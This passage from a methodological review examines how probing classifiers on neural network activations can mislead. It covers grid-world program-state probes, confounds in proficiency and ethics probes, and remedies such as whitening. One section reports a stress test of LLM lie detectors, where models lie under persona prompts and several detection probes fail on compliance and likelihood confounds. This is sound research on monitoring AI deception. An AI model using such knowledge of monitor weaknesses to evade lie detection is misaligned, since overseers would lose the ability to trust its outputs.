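The table gives approximate results for the two larger probes. The scores under the alternative rules are the raw accuracy minus the mediated measurement.

| Probe | States | Raw accuracy | Accuracy under alternative rules | Mediated measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Free | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| One hidden layer | Bound | 48% | 36% | 12 points |
| Two hidden layers | Free | 58% | 51% | 7 points |
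| Two hidden layers | Bound | 51% | 36% | 15 points |

Raw accuracy is higher for the free states, by 4 points with the smaller probe and 7 with the larger one. The mediated measurement is 8 points higher for the bound states with both probes. A reader who saw only the raw accuracies would probably conclude that the network represents the free states better, including states of a kind it never saw in training.

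The scores under the alternative rules give a reason to doubt this conclusion. The network never trained on text from those rules, yet probes predicted the alternative labels about half the time for free states, but only 36% of the time for bound states. Free states therefore seem easier for a probe to predict, whichever rules produced the labels.

One plausible explanation, which is my inference and not the paper's finding, is that many free states come soon after the start. The initial grid is in the text, and there are only five possible programs with one action and 3,125 with five, compared with 15,625 with six and almost 10 million with ten. A probe with a hidden layer might learn to infer the early states from the starting position and a record of the actions, under either set of rules. Both scores would then be high and the difference between them small. After 11 to 15 actions the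 difference could also be small, but because neither probe can keep track of the robot.

Jin and Rinard's earlier study, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics*, provides some support. Its probe with two hidden layers predicted the robot's position with 93.3% accuracy after one action, 74.9% after five and 62.9% after eight. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", the difference between the original and alternative scores was close to zero after one action and grew until the fifth.

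Other results from that study fit the explanation less well. With a more drastic change of rules, the differences in a linear probe's scores were larger at most early steps than at later ones. They were 4.9 points after one action, 14.1 after two, 9.4 after five and 4.2 after eight. These results are not strong evidence against the explanation, because a linear probe may be too weak to compute the early states by itself and that change of rules had its own problems, but they leave it unsettled.

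The network may also actually represent the bound states better, because during training it saw final grids that came after the same numbers of actions. In the earlier study, the linear probe's accuracy for direction rose from 51.5% after five actions to 59.9% after six, the shortest length in the training data. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the network was partly recalling final states from its training examples. Both explanations could be true, and publishing the two scores for each of the 15 steps would help to separate them.

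The two sets of labels are also more alike early in a program. If all five actions are equally likely, 40% of first actions are marker actions, which affect neither the robot's position nor its direction under either set of rules, so at least 40% of the labels are identical after one action. After six actions, only 0.4% of programs contain nothing but marker actions. Giving each step equal weight, such programs account for identical labels in about 7% of the free cases and 0.1% of the bound ones. This lowers the mediated measurement for free states slightly, but not enough to explain why it is 4 points rather than 12. Partial matches, such as the same position with a different direction, could lower it further.

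### Changing the alternative rules

Jin and Rinard got nearly the same results when they exchanged only "move" and "turn left". In that case, by the renaming argument, the mediated measurement equals the indirect effect, so the reversal probably also holds for the indirect effects, at least under this change of rules.

The arithmetic of the robot's direction shows why exchanging "turn left" and "turn right" gave values near zero. Number the directions clockwise, with north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3. A right turn adds 1 and a left turn subtracts 1, with 4 counting as 0 again. If the robot starts in direction d₀ and makes r right turns and l left turns, its direction is

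d = d₀ + r − l (mod 4).

With the two turns exchanged, the direction would be

d′ = d₀ + l − r (mod 4).

The first equation gives r − l = d − d₀. Substituting this into the second gives

d′ = d₀ − (d − d₀) = 2d₀ − d (mod 4).

For example, a robot that starts facing east and turns right once faces south, so d₀ is 1 and d is 2. The formula gives d′ = 0, or north, the direction the robot would face if it had turned left instead.

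A probe that can decode the true direction and the starting direction can therefore compute the alternative direction without any information about the actions in between. It needs only the axis of the starting direction, because the term 2d₀ is 0 for a robot that started facing north or south and 2 for one that started facing east or west. Whenever the robot has made an even number of turns, d′ equals d and the two labels are the same. Position works in a similar way until a rock blocks one of the two mirror-image paths and not the other.

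The three-way rotation has no such shortcut. Under the original rules, "turn left, turn right" and "turn right, turn left" both leave the robot as it was. Under the rotated rules, a robot that starts facing north ends one square north after the first program and one square west after the second. A probe with only the true state and the starting state could not tell these cases apart, so it would also need to recover the actions. The alternative labels are therefore a much better test of whether the hidden states fit the original rules better than the rotated ones.

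The earlier study's results fit this account of the mirror-image rules. Exchanging left and right lowered the score for the current state by 5.9 points for a linear probe, 2.3 for a probe with one hidden layer and 1.7 for a probe with two. To compute d′, a probe must combine the true direction with the starting axis, and a linear probe generally can't do that if the network stores them as separate features.

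Jin and Rinard also tried other probe settings in the 2024 experiment, and the trends stayed the same. The reversal is thus unlikely to be due to one particular choice of settings, although all of these probes were applied to the representations of a network trained on the same kind of text.

### What went wrong in the earlier study

The earlier study used half a million training programs, each preceded by five pairs of initial and final grids. The network learned to write a program that turned every initial grid into the matching final grid, and by the end of training 92.4% of its programs did so. While it wrote, the researchers recorded its hidden states, averaged them over the layers, and trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether there was an obstacle ahead. They combined the three accuracies using a geometric mean.

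Raw scores and differences disagreed here too. The researchers probed for states in the program from two actions before the current one to two actions after it. The differences below are between the original rules and the more drastic alternative, which changed the meaning of every action.

| State predicted | One hidden layer, score | One hidden layer, difference | Two hidden layers, score | Two hidden layers, difference |
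|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions earlier | 82.8 | 9.0 | 85.4 | 2.3 |
| Current | 79.1 | 12.4 | 82.3 | 6.2 |
| Two actions later | 72.5 | 13.4 | 77.3 | 11.6 |

Probes predicted past states most accurately, but the difference from the baseline was largest for future states. At face value, this means the network itself contributes most for states that its program hasn't reached yet. However, either of the two flaws that Jin and Rinard later found in this baseline could produce the same pattern.

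The first flaw is that the alternative rules gave the probe more turns to track, since four of the five actions turned the robot, compared with two under the original rules. If a probe knows the robot's direction but not the next action, and all actions are equally likely, it can be right 60% of the time under the original rules by predicting that the direction stays the same, but its best guess under the alternative rules is right only 40% of the time. The problem is worst for future states, where the probe has to guess. The rotation in the 2024 experiment avoids this because it keeps two turning actions and one moving action.

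The second flaw is that the visible final grids showed where the robot would end up under the true rules. This information would also help most with future states.

An experiment in the earlier paper bears on the second flaw. The researchers replaced every final grid with an empty one and made the network follow the original random programs instead of writing its own. For the probe with two hidden layers, the difference was then 5.5 points for the state two actions earlier and 5.1 for the state two actions later. For the probe with one hidden layer, it was 14.7 and 4.4. The disagreement between the raw scores and the differences mostly disappeared, so the visible final grids may have caused much of it. The comparison is confounded, because random programs are harder to anticipate than the network's own and the network had never seen empty final grids in training.

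Removing the final grids also nearly eliminated the effect of exchanging left and right. For the current state, the difference fell from 5.9 points to 0.4 for the linear probe and from 1.7 to 0.2 for the probe with two hidden layers. Under the more drastic rules, the differences were still 7.0 and 12.5 points. These remaining differences are some evidence that the network had learned the true rules, but the harder labels could account for part of them.

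#### High scores for repetitive programs

In the same study, raw scores were also misleading early in training. For about the first half of training, the network generated very repetitive programs, and at one point it produced the same nine "pick marker" actions for every specification. These actions never change the robot's position or direction, so a probe had very little to learn. As a result, the raw scores were noisy and sometimes high, even though only about 10% of the network's programs were correct.

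The difference from the scores with left and right exchanged was close to zero throughout this period, but this is not evidence that the correction worked. Exchanging left and right doesn't change the labels for programs without turns, so the difference had to be about zero whatever the network represented. The difference from the scores under the more drastic rules was erratic and often negative. Jin and Rinard suggest that some collections of programs happen to be easier under one set of rules than under the other. A baseline that is fair for random programs may therefore be unfair for the programs a half-trained network generates. Drawing the probing programs at random, as in the 2024 experiment, removes this problem.

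Later in training, once the programs had become varied, the raw scores followed the network's ability more closely. Over the second half, the score for the current state had a strong linear relationship with the share of correct programs, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the probe. The absolute scores still depended heavily on the probe. At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2 and the probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3.

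### What one synthetic language can establish

If the mediated measurements are sound, the grid-world network learned one simple kind of meaning, the states that a program passes through, from text prediction alone. This is a counterexample to some researchers' argument that a network trained only to predict text can learn surface patterns but not what the text means. The network also shows that the reversal in the earlier invented examples can occur in a trained network.

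The grid-world evidence can't show how often such reversals occur, because the programs are much simpler than ordinary text and contain no loops or conditions. Jin's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, concludes more broadly that the two studies are strong evidence that statistical models of language are "latent concept learners". This reasonably describes what happened in the grid world, but as a claim about language models in general, it extrapolates from a single synthetic domain.

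No other group appears to have published a replication of the reversal or applied the mediated measurement to a different network. Later papers mostly cite the experiment as a finding about representations. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), which studies how code models represent the roles of variables, lists it among probing results and says that it concerns models of a synthetic language.

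Research on practical coding systems still tends to compare probes with chance. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probed the hidden states of two models as they edited real software. The best probe for whether the current program was well formed reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper concludes that the hidden states encode the properties of the program. This is well supported in the sense that a probe can decode these properties, but the comparison with chance doesn't show how much the model itself learned. Probe scores are also difficult to compare across properties. Over 92% of the programs in one of the datasets compiled, and the paper gives this as the reason why probes for whether a program compiles generally did worse than probes for what it does.

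A mediated measurement would be hard to carry out here. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) uses a similar idea to test behaviour. It leaves programs unchanged, gives a model altered rules for what their symbols mean, and checks whether the model reasons by those rules or by the usual meanings. The paper notes that complete formal definitions already exist for C, Java and Python, which would allow similar tests in those languages. These definitions could in principle also supply the second set of labels for a probe. It would be harder to show that the baseline is valid, because "+" and "−" aren't interchangeable in real code.

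Other researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on a second set of labels. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require that the state be readable, that the network's output be computable from it, and that the state not follow trivially from the data or the task. A positive mediated measurement addresses only part of this, because it doesn't test whether the output depends on the state.

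*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a behavioural test that doesn't use hidden states. The experimenter gives a trained model a small new task whose correct answer depends only on the supposed state of the world, and observes how the model generalises to new inputs. In the grid world, the answer might depend only on the robot's position. A model that organises its inputs by position should then tend to give the same answer for two different programs that lead to the same square. This avoids the question of how much a separate probe has learned, but the experimenter still has to choose the tasks and how the model adapts to them, and both choices could affect the result.

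## Which confounds in the probing data can produce a high score?

A mediated measurement requires a second set of rules for the world behind the text, but most experimenters have only a set of labelled texts. Other things usually vary along with the label. For example, true statements may come from an encyclopaedia and false ones from a forum, or the most advanced language learners may all have answered the same exam question. A *confound* is a feature that varies with the label in this way and lets a probe succeed without relying on the property of interest.

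### An invented example with one confound

Suppose an experimenter collects 1,000 statements to test whether a network represents truth. Half are true, and most of the true ones have a formal style:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 50 | 450 |

A probe that calls every formal statement true is right 900 times out of 1,000. It will do equally well on held-out statements from the same sources, so the usual test doesn't reveal that the probe is detecting formality instead of truth.

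Let m be the share of statements whose style matches their truth value, here 0.9. If a probe has accuracy p on these and q on the rest, then

raw accuracy = mp + (1 − m)q.

The mismatched statements count for only a tenth of the score. A balanced test set, with 250 statements in each cell, gives them half:

| Probe | Matching cells | Mismatched cells | Raw accuracy | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
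| Uses style only | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Uses both | 96% | 40% | 90.4% | 68% |
| Uses truth only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The probe that uses only truth has the lowest raw accuracy and the highest balanced accuracy. If the dataset had contained only formal truths and informal falsehoods, the mismatched cells would be empty, and the experimenter could not tell from the data which feature a probe had used.

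A control task with random labels doesn't reveal the confound, because a probe that relies on style still scores higher on the real labels than on the random ones and so looks selective. A weaker probe doesn't help either if the network encodes style along a single direction, because any linear probe can read that direction.

Penalising large weights can even make a linear probe rely more on the confound, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain. Let λₖ be the variance of the activations along their k-th principal direction, and vₖ the probe's response to a change of one standard deviation in that direction. The penalty is then proportional to

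Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

When a direction has 25 times the variance, the penalty on the probe's weights is 25 times smaller for the same response. If style varies much more than truth in the activations, the penalised probe may rely on style even where truth would predict the labels better.

### Repeated items in older test sets

In many older datasets, the confound was the identity of the word or phrase. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for *edge probing*, in which a probe labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them. They measured the share of test items a probe could get right by remembering the label of the same item in the training data. This was 97.1% for part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank but 3.4% for a dataset of relations between nouns.

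They then removed these items and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. The table gives results for a probe with one hidden layer. The accuracies on all items are calculated from their published accuracies and percentage drops.

| Task | Repeated items | All items, trained | All items, random | Repeats removed, trained | Repeats removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1% | 97.1% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 48.8% |
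| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 70.5% | 89.3% | 59.7% | 84.6% | 38.5% |
| Whether two words have a grammatical link (English Web Treebank) | 42.4% | 83.7% | 76.2% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

The gap between the trained and random networks grew from 14 points to 35 for parts of speech, so the repeated words had hidden much of what training contributed. The gap hardly changed for grammatical links. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random network generally lost more than the trained one.

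Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased datasets largely explain why trained and random encoders had looked alike in earlier work. Their results only partly support this. Removing the repeats left less than 3% of the Penn Treebank test words, and the remaining words are unlikely to be typical. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also randomised the whole network, including the word embeddings, so a probe on the random copy could not generalise from familiar words to similar new ones. Voita and Titov, whose results they cite as the contrast, had kept ELMo's lowest layer trained. Part of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from which weights each one randomised.

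They also argue that description length may be unnecessary with large datasets, because the number of bits needed to describe a simple probe hardly depends on the representations. But description length also includes the bits needed to correct the probe's errors, which do depend on the representations.

### Language proficiency across corpora

A probe can also exploit differences between the sources of a dataset. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) asked whether text-embedding models represent how well a writer knows a foreign language. They used 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages, with levels from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). They trained five kinds of probe, three linear and two with a hidden layer, to predict the level from the activations of seven models. As a baseline, they trained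 a classifier on only text length, average sentence length and average word length.

Their measure was the quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum expected if predictions and labels were unrelated).

A perfect probe scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. Mistaking an A1 text for B2, three levels too high, carries nine times the penalty of mistaking it for A2.

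In one test, the researchers held out a fifth of the texts from the combined corpora. In the other, they trained on eight of the nine corpora and tested on the ninth, repeating this until they had tested on every corpus.

| | Same corpora | Left-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Probes' lead | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The probes' average score fell by about 35% (the paper gives 37.9%, which doesn't match the averages it reports). Their lead over three crude measurements of the text shrank by more than two thirds.

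A probe that recognises which corpus a text comes from can predict its level better, because the corpora differ in level. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are at A2 or B1, while 373 of the 488 texts in one English corpus are at B2 or above. This can't fully explain a high score, however, because on the published counts the corpus alone accounts for only about 17% of the variance in level. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also suspect that topic is a confound, since exam questions often tell learners what to write about and in what style.

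Changing the test also reversed the ranking of two models. With each probe at its best layer, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.712 on the same corpora, and E5-Large, a much smaller model, averaged 0.649. On left-out corpora, E5-Large led by 0.481 to 0.453. Using a simpler probe did not reliably reduce the drop. On Qwen3-8B, a linear regression probe fell from 0.531 to 0.248 on average across layers, while a classifier with a hidden layer fell from 0.694 to 0.406.

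Only part of the drop is evidence of confounds. The surface baseline lost 0.110, about half as much as the probes, so a left-out corpus may be a harder test. The corpora also define the levels differently, so even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of the labels. In one Portuguese corpus the level comes from the course a student attended, and in one English corpus it comes from 37 judges who compared essays in pairs.

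### Truth, compliance and likelihood in lie detection

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers asked three language models factual yes-or-no questions. The models answered truthfully when the prompt described a helpful assistant, but falsely when it described one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers collected 8,916 answers and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model would give as an assistant, even if it suited the persona.

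With these prompts, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so the mismatched cells are empty. To fill them, the researchers placed both answers to each question after the same persona prompt and reran the probes.

They also built three tests in which truth always conflicts with a suspected confound:

- **Compliance.** The instructions require an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 is "(13)", in the wrong brackets, and the false answer is "[11]", in the right ones.
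- **Likelihood.** A long quiz awards points for wrong answers, which makes the false answer much more probable as the model's next output.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, so the true answer contradicts her belief.

The table shows AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five earlier probes and a new one. All six are linear and differ mainly in their training data.

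| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with reasons to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
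| True and false statements of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two probes that scored well with separate prompts scored below chance for truth with the same prompt. Compliance is the exact opposite of truth in that test, so an AUROC of 0.032 for truth is an AUROC of 0.968 for compliance. A score that far below chance therefore doesn't mean that the probe found nothing.

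The same-prompt test also uses a true answer that the model would not have given as a flat-earther. To check whether this caused the drop, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, so using answers the model would not have given can't alone explain the drop to 0.328.

The new probe was trained on statements of fact, like the probe above it in the table, and on yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Each question appears with both answers, so truth and compliance conflict in these examples. Adding them raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break these links. The score of 0.976 with persona prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained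 no such personas.

### Ethical frameworks and rephrased questions

Rewording the test items can reveal that a probe relies on their original wording. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained linear probes on the five parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios about duty, consequences, character, justice and common sense. On Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy reached 95% for character and 84% for consequences. The duty probe was 67% accurate on the character scenarios, while the common-sense probe was only 51% accurate on the justice scenarios. They concluded that the model represents several ethical frameworks, not just one scale from bad to good.

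After submitting the paper, the researchers rephrased the test scenarios, aiming to keep their meaning, and compared the probes' predictions before and after. They describe the correlation between the two sets of predictions as low and conclude that the probes relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. But rephrasing can also change the meaning of a moral scenario, since one word may decide the answer, so the templates may not explain all of the instability.

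In another check, Xu and colleagues changed the model's activations along the directions the probes had found. This changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical judgments more accurate.

They still regard the uneven transfer between frameworks as robust, arguing that surface cues would transfer uniformly. This holds only for cues that all five parts share. A cue specific to the duty template could work on the parts that resemble it and fail on the others, so uneven transfer doesn't rule out that the probe relies on wording.

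### Tests on shifted data

The left-out corpora and the shared persona prompts both change how the confound relates to the label. A probe that keeps its score after such a change probably didn't depend much on the confounds that changed, but it may still depend on those that stayed the same. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests and 1.000 with separate prompts. With the same persona prompt, its score fell to 0.171, and von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are other confounds they haven't identified.

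A drop in accuracy on new data doesn't prove that the probe relied on a confound, because the network may encode the property differently in that data. Suppose a network represents proficiency along one direction for English and a perpendicular direction for Estonian. A linear probe trained on English would fail on Estonian even if it had relied only on proficiency.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan raise this possibility for Estonian and Arabic, the only non-Indo-European languages in their study, which had the lowest left-out scores in the final layer of Qwen3-4B. The low scores could also have other explanations. Of the 209 Arabic texts, 191 are at B1 or B2, and a high kappa is hard to achieve when the levels vary so little. The Estonian corpus is the largest of the nine, so leaving it out removes more than a fifth of the texts.

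The lie-detection results are easier to interpret because one linear probe on Llama scored above 0.97 both with separate prompts and with the same persona prompt. The model must therefore encode truth similarly enough in both settings for one probe to work, so the other probes failed because of the directions they learned. In the proficiency study, no probe transferred well, so both explanations remain possible. Training a new probe on the left-out corpus, with topic and task balanced across levels, would help to distinguish them. A high score would show that proficiency is decodable there, but in a form the original probe could not use.

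### Matched pairs

In the invented example, the experimenter could write each statement in both styles. If there were 500 original statements, half true and half false, every cell of the table would then contain 250 statements, and style would no longer predict truth. The experimenter would have to keep both versions of a statement together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe may label a test statement correctly only because it was trained on the other version.

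Matching removes only the differences the experimenter thought of. The fourth probe in the lie-detection table was trained on DolusChat, a dataset of nearly 130,000 replies that pairs a true and a false reply to the same prompt. This prevents the prompt from revealing the label, and the probe's score hardly changed when both answers followed the same persona prompt. But the pairs did not separate truth from compliance, and the probe had the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032.

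The confound a probe learns also depends on the model. With the same training data, the DolusChat probe scored 0.989 for compliance on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B. A dataset that worked for one model may therefore not work for another.

### Conditioning on a baseline representation

When an experimenter can measure a confound but not balance it, subtracting the confound's score from the probe's score can be misleading. In the invented example, the probe that uses both features is only 0.4 points more accurate than predicting from style alone, although it is right 68% of the time on the balanced set.

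Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Probing*, instead ask how much a representation adds to what a probe can already predict from a baseline. With B for the baseline, R for the representation and Y for the label, the usable information that R adds is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R).

The experimenter trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtracts the second probe's loss from the first's.

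Suppose style and a feature of the network each match the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Style alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, and the two together leave 0.26, so the feature adds 0.21 bits. The difference between their accuracies is zero, so it doesn't measure this added information.

Conditioning on a baseline works only for confounds that the baseline contains in a form the probe can use. A baseline of word embeddings would account for much of the vocabulary, but it might not capture whether an answer complied with an instruction. Conditioning also can't make up for combinations of confound and label that are missing from the data. If style determined every label, H_V(Y|B) would be zero for a suitable probe, and the representation couldn't reduce it further, whatever it encoded.

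### The strongest surface-feature classifier

Another option is to train a classifier on every surface feature that might matter and credit the network only with the amount by which the probe outperforms that classifier. *Excess Separability*, a single-author preprint, applies this method to benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. The probe is trained to distinguish questions that may have been in the training data from questions that were not.

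These two sets often come from different periods, so they differ in topic and style. The preprint cites an earlier probe that reached an AUROC of 0.698 on such a dataset. The same method scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models deliberately trained on some of a benchmark's questions but not others. Those models had seen the questions only once or twice, so weak memory could also explain part of the difference.

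The surface classifier in the preprint uses averaged input embeddings, short character sequences, simple measurements such as length and punctuation, and statistics from a second language model. The obvious measure is the probe's lead over this classifier at the best layer. In simulations without any contamination, a test based on this lead should have given a false alarm 5% of the time. The actual rate depended on the number of surface features:

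| Surface features | Accuracy of the surface classifier | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

With a fixed number of examples, the extra features made the classifier harder to train, so its accuracy fell and the probe's lead over it grew. Adding many features may therefore weaken the control, and the experimenter has to check the control's accuracy as carefully as the probe's.

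The preprint tries to avoid this confound by measuring how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The surface classifier has the same score at every layer, so that score cancels out when layers are compared. However, surface features may be easier for a probe to read at some layers than at others. To correct for that, the method splits questions the model has not seen into two groups with different surface features and measures how well a probe separates the groups at each layer.

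On real models, these baseline accuracies varied by up to 29.1 points between layers, so the correction could be large. It was also unstable, with a standard deviation across splits 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution used for the test. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once the calculation included this uncertainty. The preprint reports no contamination in any of its tests and leaves open whether language models have a direction for familiar text.

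### Whitening

Whitening is useful when the experimenter doesn't know what the confound is. It rescales the activations along their principal directions so that every direction has the same variance. The penalty on the probe's weights then becomes Σ vₖ², which no longer favours high-variance features.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with one core feature, one confound and many noise features. The confound matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples and 50% of the test examples, and its scale was five times that of the core feature. Without whitening, the probe relied heavily on the confound and used the noise features to fit the exceptions. With whitening, it was almost perfectly accurate on the test data when there were fewer noise features than training examples, and it still did much better than the unwhitened probe when there were more. The researchers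 also report improvements on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations.

Whitening removes the advantage of scale but not the correlation between confound and label. Holstege and colleagues prove a formula for the probe's weights in very large datasets with more noise features than examples. From it, the confound's influence as a share of the core feature's is

ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²),

after correcting for the confound's larger scale. Here ρ is 2m − 1, with m again the share of examples where confound and label match, and σ is the noise in each feature, which the formula assumes is equal for both. With the experiment's values, ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the confound has about 2% as much influence as the core feature. If both features were ten times noisier, it would have 59%.

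The experiment therefore tests whitening under favourable conditions, because the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly. When the property can be decoded only weakly, a confound improves predictions on the training distribution, so a probe trained on whitened activations will still use it. Whitening can also amplify directions that contain mostly noise, especially when there are about as many features as examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling. The adjustment matters when a probe uses 4,096 activations from a language model and a dataset of a few thousand texts.
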